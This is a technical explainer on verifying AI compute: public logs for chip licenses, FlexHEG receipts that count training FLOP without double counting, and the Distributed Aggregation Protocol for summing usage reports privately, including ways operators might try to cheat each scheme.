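Chrome and Safari have required website certificates to be logged since 2018, and Firefox has since February 2025. Most of the system still follows the 2013 design rather than the 2021 revision, although operators are moving to a newer kind of log that serves its Merkle tree as plain files and costs less to run. Developers have had to support both, as the mailing-list thread *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025) illustrates. The number of certificates is also growing because each one lasts for less time. Their maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days in 2029.

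Signatures that can withstand quantum computers will also make every entry larger. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, are working on a design called Merkle Tree Certificates to cope with this. Each authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and other parties would countersign the log and could keep a copy. The certificate would consist of these signatures and an inclusion proof, so an unlogged certificate could not exist. A license for an AI chip could work much the same way.

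### A license that works only if it is logged

No published licensing design appears to include a public log. The steps below illustrate how one could add a log to Petrie's 2024 scheme, in which a signed file allows one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles.

1. The authority signs a license for one chip and submits it to the log. The operator accepts only entries with the authority's signature, which keeps out spam.
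2. Once an hour, the operator adds the new licenses to the tree and signs the new root.
3. The witnesses fetch the new entries, check that the log has only grown, and countersign the root.
4. The authority sends the owner the license together with its inclusion proof, the signed root and the countersignatures.
5. The chip makes Petrie's four checks on the license. It then works out the root from the license and the proof, and confirms that the operator and enough witnesses have signed that root.

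All of this works without a network connection. The chip can use any countersigned root that covers its license, even if it is not the latest. Its firmware has to contain the public keys of the operator and the witnesses, just as it contains the authority's key in Petrie's design.

With a million licenses in the log, the proof is 640 bytes. The root and five ordinary signatures of 64 bytes each bring the total to about one kilobyte. For chip updates, Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that resist quantum computers. Five of the smallest signatures in ML-DSA, a standard for such signatures, would take up about 12 kilobytes, which an owner could still send by email. A fleet of a million chips that each used a license every 6.8 days would add about 54 million entries a year and lengthen the proof to only 26 hashes.

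The log would fit less easily with Petrie's later design, in which each chip has thousands of security blocks that each need their own licenses. With 3.65 trillion licenses in the log, each proof would still need only 42 hashes, but at 200 bytes per entry the log would fill about 730 terabytes. The authority could shrink it by logging one entry for all the licenses that a chip receives at a time. Checking the proofs would be the larger problem, because each tiny block would have to do it separately or rely on a shared circuit, which would be the kind of single target that the design is meant to avoid.

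Browsers accept a log's promise to add a certificate because their users will not wait for the log to update. A chip can require proof that a license is already in the log, since its owner can order the next license days before the current one expires. This avoids the period in Certificate Transparency when a certificate works but is not yet visible in the log.

Apple already applies the principle of refusing what has not been logged. Its Private Cloud Compute servers, announced in June 2024, handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple says it records every version of the server software in a public append-only log and that a user's device will send data only to servers that can attest to running logged software. This ensures that outside researchers can tell which software to examine, but the device does not check whether that software is safe.

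A license log would operate in a more hostile setting. An iPhone owner has no reason to interfere with a check that protects them by blocking the transfer of data. A failed license check would stop an AI chip from working for its owner, who has physical access to it and may have a strong motive to disable the check. The log would therefore not prevent physical attacks on licensing, and altered firmware could bypass the log as easily as the license.

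### What an authority could no longer do in secret

Suppose two countries, each with its own licensing authority, agree that each may license up to 100,000 AI chips. One authority wants to run another 10,000 chips in a military data center. Under the basic scheme, it could sign the licenses without telling anyone. With the log, the chips would not start unless the authority entered their licenses where the other country could see them. Licenses issued to favour an ally or a friendly company would also appear in the log.

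To get around this, the authority could persuade the operator to keep a second version of the log for those 10,000 chips. An isolated chip could not detect this, because it cannot compare the version it receives with anyone else's. Countersignatures are therefore essential, and in a treaty each side would presumably want its own witnesses. Requiring four signatures out of five, with two witnesses from each country and one from a neutral body, would give each country a veto, so either could halt the other's data centers by refusing to sign. Requiring three would remove the veto, but the fraud could then succeed if a single witness signed both versions.

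The log would also help if somebody stole the authority's secret key. Forged licenses would be useless until they were in the log, where the authority could spot licenses it never issued. In the earlier example, chip B had used more than its ledger showed, and the accountant discovered a missing or forged license only after the chip had run on it. With mandatory logging, the accountant can take the "issued" column straight from the log, so a clerical error can't leave a license out.

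The authority and the chip maker could still cheat if they worked together. The chip maker could sign a version of the firmware that skips the log check and install it only on favoured chips. The remedy is a second log, for firmware, like the one Apple keeps. Outsiders would then have to confirm through attestation that the chips run a logged version.

Even an honestly run log may reveal a bad license too late. A monitor might read the entry an hour after the chip has started, and recalling the license would not help, because the owner can block the recall message. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that refusing to renew a license is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. A chip with one of Petrie's example licenses could then keep running for 6.8 days.

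A waiting period would give monitors time to examine a license before the chip accepts it. The chip could require two countersigned roots, one that covers its license and another at least 24 places later in the sequence. If the witnesses never countersign more than one root an hour, the license will have been public for about a day before the chip accepts it. The chip would not need a trustworthy clock, because the witnesses' limit on countersigning would enforce the delay. Owners would have to order their licenses a day earlier.

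### Proving that a license was never issued

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also raise the harder task of showing that a license was never issued. One state may want to show another that a certain chip has no license and so cannot be running, even though nobody may inspect the chip. Proving that an authority issued a license is easy, since the license itself is the proof. In the companion volume on technical options, Petrie and Aarne consider the same problem for firmware updates. They think showing that someone did *not* sign an update would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

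A mandatory log makes it easier to show that a chip has no usable license. A compliant chip will reject any license that is not in the log, so it is enough to show that the log has none for that chip, even if the authority may have signed some in private.

The simplest way to check the log is to read all of it. At 200 bytes per license, a year's entries for a million chips come to about 11 gigabytes, which a government or a research group can easily download, verify against the signed root and search. This works only if the entries are readable. Companies may insist that the log show only hashes, in which case checkers would need another method.

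Each chip's licenses could be numbered consecutively. Petrie's chips accept any license with a higher number than the last, so a gap in the numbers is only weak evidence that a license is missing from the log. If a chip accepted only the next number, a log that contained its licenses 3 and 5 would show that license 4 was missing.

Consecutive numbers can reveal a license missing from the middle of the log, but not one missing from the end. If the log stops at license 3, the numbers alone cannot show whether the authority has signed a fourth. The chip could sign a statement that 3 is the highest number it has accepted, but the statement covers only the time up to the signature. A chip that signed one in January and has not reported since might have accepted license 4 in February. The authority could also sign two licenses with the number 4, a small one for the public record and a large one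 for the chip. Consecutive numbering therefore still depends on the log to rule out secret licenses and on the chip to keep reporting.

Sorting the entries is more promising. *Verifiable Compliance Records for AI Usage Preferences* (Reilly, 2026) proposes this method to let companies that collect web pages for AI show that they respected publishers' wishes. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Each company would sort its records by website before building the tree, so that each site's records are next to each other. When a publisher asks for its records, the company has to return them with the entries just before and just after, so the publisher can see that nothing is missing in between.

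The authority could sort each day's license entries by chip ID. To show that chip 50 received no license, it would produce the entries for chips 49 and 52 with proofs that they are adjacent. However, a dishonest authority could put chip 50's license out of order and still give the chip a valid inclusion proof. The chip could check that its neighbours are in order, but this might not reveal the problem, because the authority could hide the license in a second sorted run of entries after the first. Only someone who reads the entire tree can be sure that it is sorted.

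A verifiable map closes this loophole by giving every chip one fixed place in the tree. In a toy version with four places, the last two binary digits of the hash of a chip's ID determine its place. Suppose they are 10 for our chip, which is the place of entry C in the diagram above. C contains the chip's license if it has one, and otherwise a standard value that means "empty". If C is empty, the same three steps as before, with the same two extra hashes, prove it. The chip accepts only proofs for its own place, so the authority cannot show an empty place to an inspector and a license to the chip under the same root.

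A real map would use all 256 bits of the hash, and almost all of its places would be empty. The hashes of empty regions are known in advance, so the proof can omit them. For a million chips, the proof needs about 20 hashes plus 32 bytes to mark which hashes were omitted, or about 670 bytes in total.

The contents of a map can change, so the authority could insert a license on Tuesday, let the chip load it, and remove it on Wednesday before anyone checks. Every root of the map therefore has to go into an append-only log, and the proof of emptiness has to cover every root. With one root per day, a year's proof would be about 245 kilobytes for one chip and about 2.5 gigabytes for 10,000 chips. ENC, a draft protocol for recording events, combines a log and a map in this way, using Certificate Transparency proofs for the log and separate proofs of presence or absence for its current state.

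A map seems the better of the two answers because it does not require the chip to report anything. Even so, a year without new licenses does not prove that a chip was idle, because the owner may have stored some from the year before. If the authority allows two unused licenses per chip, as in the earlier example, the chip could have run for almost 14 days. The proof also assumes that the chip obeys the licensing rules, which an inspector may not be able to confirm without seeing the chip.

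### Who would object to a bad license

A log makes a bad license visible, but someone still has to recognise it as bad. Laurie and colleagues say that the web's logs do not detect false certificates themselves and rely on interested parties to find them. Google, for example, knows which certificates it has ordered for its domains and has good reason to object to any others.

Licenses have no natural complainant, because the owner who receives an improper license benefits from it and will keep quiet. Rival companies, other governments and campaigners have a reason to object, but they do not know what the authority was supposed to approve. They would need published rules to compare the log with, such as a limit on chips per country, a list of approved owners, or a requirement that each license refer to a completed safety audit. If the authority decides case by case, an outsider could read every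 entry and still have no grounds for calling any of them improper.

The entry also identifies only the chip, not who is actually using it or for what. An authority that wanted to help an ally could license chips registered to an innocent-looking company and lend them out. Guarding against this requires inspections and ownership records, which a log cannot replace.

### Keeping fleet sizes private

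Companies would have good reason to dislike a public log of licenses, because competitors could use it to count the chips licensed to each owner, see each fleet grow and notice when licenses ran out faster than usual. Laurie and colleagues warn of a similar problem on the web, where attackers can use Certificate Transparency logs to discover domain names that would otherwise be hard to find.

One way to keep the log from revealing which chips are licensed is to log only a hash of each license. The hashed data has to include a long random number, because chip IDs are easy to guess. An ID like 7F3A-0091, from the sample report, has eight hexadecimal digits and so about 4.3 billion possible values, which a single GPU could hash in seconds. With the random number included, only the owner, the authority and anyone they share it with can link the entry to a chip.

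If the log is a map, the random number has to stay the same for the chip's whole life. Otherwise the authority could use a new number to put a second license in a new place, and a proof that the first place is empty would not rule out a license elsewhere in the map.

Full secrecy would defeat the log's purpose, though, because monitors who see only hashes can count the licenses but cannot tell whether the authority's allies received them. A partial solution would leave the country and the allowance readable and hash the rest, so that a treaty partner could add up each country's total immediately. The log could reveal the owner's name after six months. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest giving regulators access to detailed logs of AI workloads only after a set delay, when the developer's secrets are less valuable. However, a favour to an ally might also stay hidden for the length of the delay.

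Even then, the signed root reveals the number of entries. Reilly faces the same problem with web records and would let companies add dummy entries. In a license log, a dummy entry could hide a real license, so the authority would have to open its dummies later and show that they were empty.

Another option is to let only certain people read the log, such as the parties to a treaty and their inspectors. The 2013 Certificate Transparency specification forbids log operators to put any conditions on access. A license log could be more restrictive and still work if its readers included people who would object to any problems they found.

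### One signed root for a day of usage reports

Data centers could use the same trees for their chips' usage reports. A site with 10,000 chips that report hourly collects 240,000 reports a day. At midnight it closes the batch, builds a Merkle tree over the reports and publishes the signed root. An auditor can later pick any chip and hour and ask for the report, along with an inclusion proof of at most 18 hashes. The proof will fail if the data center has altered the report since publishing the root.

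Reilly's draft describes most of what this would require. Each batch covers no more than 24 hours. Its signed statement gives the start and end times, the root, the number of records and a reference to the previous statement, so that nobody can quietly drop a day from the series. Only the root is public, and each publisher can see only the records for its own websites. Reilly would also register the statements with an outside log, because a company could otherwise keep two series and show them to different people.

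If the data center sorts the reports by chip ID and then by sequence number, all 24 reports from one chip are next to each other, and duplicates are easy to find and remove. A chip's owner or an auditor can ask for the whole group, along with the entries on either side, and confirm that the data center has left nothing out of the group it handed over. If the data center never put one of the chip's reports in the tree, there will usually be a gap in the sequence numbers.

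These checks require the number of records to be public, so anyone can divide it by 24 to learn how many chips the site has. Dummy reports could disguise the chip count, but they have the same drawback as dummy licenses.

A more basic weakness of web records, which Reilly acknowledges, is that companies write their own, and no protocol can stop them from writing false ones. A false record would still be a specific signed claim, which a publisher with good records of its own could later disprove. Usage reports have an advantage here because each chip signs its own, but they are still only as accurate as the chip's counter.

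An ordinary Merkle root commits to the reports but not to their sum. The data center could publish a correct root and a false total, and an auditor who sampled a few reports would not notice. To prevent this, each node in the tree can include a subtotal. Suppose the four entries in the diagram are reports of an hour's work, with 3.0, 2.9, 0.4 and 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Then the subtotal is 5.9 at p, 3.5 at q and 9.4 at the root, and each hash covers the subtotals below it. Someone who checks report C receives d and p with their values, 3.1 and 5.9, and confirms that 0.4 + 3.1 + 5.9 = 9.4. The checker must also reject negative values, or the data center could add a fictitious report of −3.0 to lower the total. The check reveals the neighbouring chip's reading, so it is more suitable for an auditor than for a competitor.

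Reilly lists late records as an open question, because adding one to a closed batch would change the order of the sorted tree. A data center could put a late usage report into the next day's batch, where its time field would show that it belonged to the day before. The first day's root would not change, but that day's total would be too low until the data center published a signed correction.

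## FlexHEG receipts: counting shared work once

An accurate daily total for a data center may still not show whether any model has crossed a legal threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to each model, and training one model may occupy some of the chips at several sites for months. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a developer could exploit this. It could use a whole facility for one training run but claim that 80 percent of the computing went to answering users' questions, or it could present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs. The usage reports would be accurate in both cases because they cover only how much each chip computed.

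The work done by a set of chips can be added up directly, because each operation takes place on exactly one chip. The work that went into a model is harder to total because models can share work. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a base model and another 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make each of two specialised versions of it. The chips have performed 10.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each version took 9.5 × 10²⁴, so adding the two versions gives 19 × 10²⁴, which counts the base model twice. If the developer then averages the two versions into a single model, that model's total is 10.5 × 10²⁴, which is over the EU threshold even though neither version was. To get this figure, an accountant has to know that both versions include the same 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

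With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, hardware next to each AI chip would track such overlaps. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, and the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) listed a maximum FLOP count as one thing the hardware might check. ARIA, a British government research agency, later commissioned a three-part study. The second part, by Petrie and Aarne, describes how to count FLOP across many chips.

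### The guarantee processor and the interlock

In the FlexHEG design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a much smaller auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's more robust version routes all data and instructions for the AI chip through a component they call the interlock. This lets the guarantee processor read the traffic, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and attach signed statements. Petrie and colleagues use "receipt" to mean a signed statement of which data a chip processed and how. The receipts relevant here record how much computation contributed to a result, which might be a finished model or intermediate numbers being sent to another chip.

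Before a job starts, each guarantee processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends the key in encrypted form, only to the chips that should receive the data. A guarantee processor can therefore recognise data from another FlexHEG device and treat all other data as coming from outside.

Auditors would need to trust less of the AI chip, whose design is usually secret, because the guarantee processor can be small and open-source. But the interlock still has to measure how many FLOP its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can do this using the chip's performance counters, the code the chip runs or the chip's power use. Receipts therefore depend on a reliable meter, as usage reports do.

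The receipts also depend on the enclosure, which has to reveal or respond to tampering while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne know of four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the relevant US standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

Passing all traffic through the interlock could slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's own, or about 3 percent for the faster links between neighbouring GPUs. These figures cover only the encryption. Ansari found no published figure for how much passing everything through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

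### Why a single tally fails

The obvious method is to label each piece of data with the number of FLOP behind it. A chip that receives data would add the label to its own tally. Petrie and Aarne show with a small example how this goes wrong:

1. The first chip does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to a second chip, labelled 2,000.
2. The second chip does another 1,000 FLOP and sends its result back, labelled 3,000.
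3. The first chip adds 3,000 to the 2,000 already on its tally and gets 5,000.

The true total is 3,000 FLOP. The first chip counted its own 2,000 FLOP twice, because the label that came back already included them.

The error grows quickly if the chips keep exchanging results. Even if neither does any more work, the tally reaches 8,000 at the next message, then 13,000, and 233,000 after ten messages. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so a single tally would soon be useless.

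Keeping the larger of the two numbers, 3,000, would give the right answer here, but not in general. If two chips had independently done 2,000 and 1,000 FLOP and then combined their results, the larger number would be 2,000, but the correct total would be 3,000. A single number for each result isn't enough to determine how much work the results share.

### One entry for each source

Petrie and Aarne's solution is a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed:

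1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to empty its memory, then back on.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets the FLOP counter for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its entire log first.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two values.

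The first two steps separate one job from the next. An empty memory holds nothing from earlier work, so the chip's count can safely restart at zero. The lifetime counter in a usage report would not work here, because it would attribute all the chip's work since manufacture to a new model.

The fourth step prevents double counting. A session's counter only rises, so the higher of two readings is the later one and already includes all the work in the lower one. A duplicate message therefore changes nothing, and neither does an old message that arrives after a newer one. A lost message does no harm either, because the data in it never arrived and can't have contributed to anything. Databases spread over many servers use the same rule, called a "grow-only counter", to count events such as page views.

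The example below uses invented figures and shows three chips running a short job. In step 2, B also sends C a copy of its result, but the network delays the copy until step 6.

| Step | Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000 |
| 2 | B does 1,000 FLOP and sends the result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000 |
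| 3 | C does 500 FLOP | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 500 |
| 4 | A does 400 FLOP and sends the result to C | A 2,400, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,400, B 1,000, C 500 |
| 5 | B does 600 FLOP on something else | A 2,400, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,600 | A 2,400, B 1,000, C 500 |
| 6 | B's delayed message from step 2 reaches C | A 2,400, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,600 | A 2,400, B 1,000, C 500 |

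C's final result took 2,400 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,900 FLOP. The three chips together did 4,500, but B's last 600 never reached C, so C's log correctly leaves them out. With single tallies, C's total would have been 10,900.

Keeping the higher value means that a reading that is too high never comes down. If a faulty chip passed on an entry of 10²⁸ FLOP for some source, that entry would spread to every chip that later used the data. An attacker might do this deliberately. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, all the chips that receive data from one source share a key with it, so someone who broke into one of them could forge messages from that source. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the source occasionally sign for its past messages with a private key that it never shares. A stricter rule could require every source to sign its own entry, but a 64-byte signature on each entry would more than triple the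 size of the log.

### How large the log gets

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a session ID and 12 bytes for the FLOP count, which can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10²⁸ and is ample. One more bit marks whether the source is a chip or outside data. A million sources thus need about 28 megabytes, in line with their rounded figure of 30. A log with many entries for outside data would take more space because each of those entries contains a 32-byte hash.

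A million sources can come from fewer than a million chips, because every power cycle creates a new source. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, with 466 interruptions in 54 days. If Meta had power-cycled the whole cluster at each interruption, the final log would have had about 7.5 million entries and taken up 210 megabytes, which is still easy to store.

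Sending the log may be more of a burden. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically send one another. A fast network card, at 100 gigabytes a second, would send the log in 0.3 milliseconds and a gigabyte of data in 10 milliseconds, an overhead of 3 percent. But if a chip sends its data in pieces of 10 megabytes, the log is three times as large as the data it accompanies.

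One proposed remedy is to have intermediate devices summarise groups of chips. A single guarantee processor could also manage several chips in one enclosure. With 72 chips to an enclosure, a million chips would need only about 14,000 entries, or 0.4 megabytes. But the groups would have to stay fixed during a job. If one log had an entry for a whole rack and another had an entry for a single chip in that rack, nobody could tell whether the rack's entry already included the chip's work.

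### From exact figures to "less than L FLOP"

When a result leaves the system, the guarantee processor can issue a certificate with the full log. For a new model, the receipts should lead back to the random numbers that training started from, with no unexplained inputs on the way. Companies would be reluctant to show outsiders this much, so Petrie and colleagues would have guarantee processors combine detailed receipts into vaguer ones. For the result in the three-chip example, which we can call K, the receipts might be:

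| Receipt | Example | What the auditor no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures per chip | A, B and C contributed 2,400, 1,000 and 500 FLOP to K | The data and the individual operations |
| Exact total | K took 3,900 FLOP | Which chips did the work |
| Upper limit | K took less than 5,000 FLOP | How far K is below the limit |

With the first receipt, an auditor can compare each entry with the chip's usage reports. If B's lifetime counter rose by only 700 during a session in which B supposedly contributed 1,000 FLOP to K, one of the figures is wrong. The second receipt doesn't allow this check but still gives the auditor an exact figure to compare with the site's total. The third is enough to show that K complies with a limit, but too imprecise to help reconcile the site's accounts.

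The loss matters most when somebody combines two results. An auditor who has the full logs for the two specialised models described earlier can merge the logs source by source and find that the average of the two models took 10.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the receipts show only that each model took 9.5 × 10²⁴, the total could be anywhere from 9.5 to 19 × 10²⁴, depending on how much work the models share. If each receipt shows only "less than 10²⁵", the auditor knows only that the total is less than 2 × 10²⁵ and can't tell whether it is over the threshold.

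The guarantee processors should therefore merge the full logs before rounding. Petrie and Aarne would attach the detailed log to exported data for this reason. The owner could keep the log encrypted, load it when combining models and give outsiders only the final limit. A vague receipt could also include a hash of the detailed one, so that the owner could not substitute a different log in a later dispute.

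An auditor who sees only "less than 10²⁵" has to trust that the guarantee processor did the merging correctly. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could replace that trust. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that such proofs require far too much computation for AI at present. Where an automatic check is impossible, Petrie and colleagues would let the verifier's representative study the detailed receipts in a controlled environment and leave with only what they can remember.

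### Earlier results disguised as outside data

The log counts earlier work only if that work arrives with its own log. A developer could train a model up to the limit, take it out of the system, and load it again as "training data" for a new run whose count starts at zero. Two clusters could also secretly work on one model by exchanging results disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering, and their defence starts with recording the hash and size of everything that comes in from outside.

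The developer would then have to account for each hash in one of two ways. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling, and sign a statement that humans produced them. Or the developer could show that the data are old, for example because their hash appeared on a public blockchain months earlier. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each workload is capped at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data must be at least three months old. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, so 27 months plus the running time is more accurate. They think a delay of a few seconds may be enough to hinder clusters that work in parallel, which the interlock could impose by holding the data back.

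A successful inspection establishes that there was no earlier computation to count. The three-month delay only slows the developer down, and afterward the earlier 10²⁶ FLOP are still missing from the new model's log.

Small amounts of outside data could enter without an explanation, as long as the log kept a running total. This would work fairly well against smuggled models. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the one in Meta's account, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so bringing it in under an allowance of one gigabyte a day would take more than two years. It would work less well against text written by another model, which takes up much less space and can still pass on some of what that model learned. An auditor who samples the data would have to distinguish such text from human writing, which may be difficult. Petrie and colleagues list smuggled computation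 as an open problem, though they expect it to be solvable.

### Streaming data and unsent work

A chip may still be computing while it sends a long result. The log is sent before the data, so later work could affect the end of the result without being counted. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the transmission ended, because otherwise another chip's work could enter the result unrecorded.

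The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up. Suppose a chip has done 10,000 FLOP and declares 10,050. Later it has done 20,000 and declares 20,050. The receiver keeps only the higher value, so the error is still 50. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an allowance for 10 milliseconds is 10¹³ FLOP. Across 10,000 chips, that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold.

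Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that the log may miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for a model to learn from. Suppose 100 chips each perform 10¹⁸ FLOP on the same problem, and only the one that solves it sends anything. The log for the training data would show 10¹⁸ FLOP, although the developer used 10²⁰ to get the solution. Petrie and Aarne offer no remedy. The usage reports would include the other 99 chips, but would not link their work to the model.

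The method can also count too much. A chip sends its whole log with every message, so if a chip from a different job sent one short status message to a chip in a training run, all the work in the sender's log would be added to the total for the model being trained. Running two jobs in a row without a power cycle has a similar effect. The log's total is therefore the most work that could have influenced the result. Overcounting can't make a model that is over a limit appear to be under it, but honest developers would have to keep their jobs strictly apart to avoid inflated totals.

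Receipts also don't record what happens to a model after it leaves FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could combine several models, each below the limit, into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable model, and no receipt would cover the whole system even though every receipt was correct. They suggest setting limits conservatively and having regulators look for many similar training runs happening at once.

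### A design without a prototype

As far as published work shows, no one has built hardware that issues or merges FlexHEG receipts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls FlexHEG "a proposed technology". The only prototype that the technical volume mentions measures a chip's power use. The FLOP-counting method is described as a sketch, and no test of it on a real training run appears to have been published.

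Petrie and Aarne hoped in 2025 for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, most likely by modifying the network cards that connect AI servers. If the parts were easy to add to existing machines, deployment might take two to four years. If chip makers had to build them in, it might take roughly four to eight years from the start of serious work for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

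Software could provide some of this sooner. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on signed records of how a developer trained a model that rely on security features processors already have. An auditor could use these records to see which software and data went into a run. The records would be less secure against an owner with physical access to the machines, and a developer who wanted to hide a run could use software that keeps no record.

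## The Distributed Aggregation Protocol: adding reports without reading them

Companies would not want hourly usage reports to reveal their training runs, and states would be at least as reluctant. Petrie and colleagues warn that current ways of verifying AI development would require openness that could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology between rivals. But an authority that monitors a country's total use of AI chips needs only the sum of the readings.

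Software companies that collect statistics from their users face a similar conflict, and some use the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), which lets two servers add up readings that neither can see. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, work began in February 2021, when engineers from Divvi Up, which runs such servers, joined others from Cloudflare Research and Mozilla. The IETF has not yet published DAP as a standard. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) describe revision 20, dated 21 October, in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*. That revision still awaited changes and the completion of a companion document on the cryptography.

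### Two shares of every reading

The arithmetic comes from Prio, a scheme that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford University published in 2017. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used a system built on Prio to gather statistics from exposure-notification apps.

Suppose one chip has done 40 units of work and another has done 25. All sums are modulo 101, so whenever a result reaches 101, we subtract 101. Each chip picks a random number from 0 to 100 as one share of its reading, then works out the other share so that the two add up to the reading. It sends one share to a server called the Leader and the other to a server called the Helper.

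| | Reading | Leader's share | Helper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 40 | 73 | 68 |
| Chip 2 | 25 | 90 | 36 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 65 | 62 | 3 |

For chip 1, 73 + 68 = 141, and subtracting 101 leaves 40. The Leader adds up its column and gets 62, and the Helper adds up its column and gets 3. They send these sums to the authority, which adds them to get 65.

The Leader learns nothing about chip 1's reading from the number 73, because the reading could still be any of the 101 possible values, depending on the Helper's number. For example, the reading is 40 if the Helper holds 68 and 41 if the Helper holds 69.

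The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 101, for example, a true total of 120 would come out as 19. The imaginary chip from the first section performs at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If it reports in units of a trillion FLOP, its highest hourly reading is 3.6 million, and 10,000 such chips can reach a total of 864 billion in a day. A 64-bit modulus is easily large enough for this.

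Each chip encrypts both shares and sends them to the Leader, which forwards the Helper's share but cannot read it. The servers also encrypt their sums for the authority, so neither server learns the total.

The readings stay secret as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is correct only if both are honest. Suppose the Helper subtracts 10 from its sum and sends 94, which is −7 modulo 101. The authority then gets 62 + 94 = 156, which is 55 modulo 101, and cannot tell that the true total is 65. This is a serious weakness for a compute record, because a company or country that wants a low total might also want to run one of the servers.

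One remedy, which is not part of DAP, would have chips sign each share and give each server its own auditor. The Helper's auditor would add up the Helper's signed shares and compare the result with the sum it sent. An auditor who sees only one column of the table learns no more about the readings than the server does. The two auditors must not show each other the shares, and the servers would have to keep the shares until the audit was over.

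### Proving that a hidden reading is in range

A chip could also lower the total by sending shares of 96, which is the same as −5 modulo 101. If a third chip did this, the total would fall from 65 to 60. The servers would not detect it, because shares of 96 look as random as any others.

Prio3, the version of Prio that DAP can use for sums, therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof to each report. If the allowed range is 0 to 63, the proof works roughly like this:

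1. The chip writes its reading as six binary digits, so 40 becomes 101000, and splits each digit into two shares.
2. Each server multiplies its shares of the digits by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results. This gives it a share of the reading.
3. The servers then have to confirm that every hidden digit is a 0 or a 1. A digit x passes if x × (x − 1) = 0. If the chip had used 7 as a "digit", the product would be 42.
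4. The servers cannot multiply hidden numbers by themselves. The chip supplies extra data that lets them test all the products together by exchanging short messages. With a modulus as large as real systems use, a false proof almost never passes.

Six binary digits cannot represent 96, so the servers would reject that report without learning anything else about it.

The test depends on a secret key that the two servers share. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that anyone who sends reports and knows this key could forge a proof for an impossible reading. A company that ran one of the servers would know the key, so it could use altered chips to submit negative readings. This is another reason not to let the chips' owners run either server.

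A reading can be in range and still be false, and DAP does not try to prevent this. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a user who spends 30 seconds on a task and reports 60. Similarly, a chip that has done 40 units of work can report 4. Only a secure meter can supply a true count. The chip also has to split the reading itself, because if software on the host computer did it, the operator could replace the 40 with a 4 before the proof was made.

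### Replays, time windows and late reports

Each DAP report contains a random 16-byte ID. Both servers store the IDs of the reports they have added and reject any report that repeats one. Before the authority gets a total, the servers compare the number of reports and a checksum of their IDs to make sure they have added the same set.

Batching reports by time suits a compute record best. The chips round the times in their reports, for example to the hour, and the servers keep a running sum for each hour. The authority can ask for the total over any continuous stretch of hours, such as a day, but its requests cannot overlap. If it has collected Monday's total, it cannot also ask for Monday morning's. Otherwise it could learn about shorter and shorter periods by subtracting one total from another.

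For the same reason, servers permanently reject any report that arrives after the authority has collected its batch. Suppose the authority has received the total of 65, and a third chip's reading of 31 arrives late. If the servers released a new total of 96, the authority could subtract 65 and learn the third chip's exact reading.

This is reasonable for statistics about people. Geoghegan and colleagues do not expect a user's device to resend a failed report, since losing a few hardly affects an aggregate over a large group. In a compute record, the missing reports may be the ones that matter most, and an owner could hide work by sending reports late.

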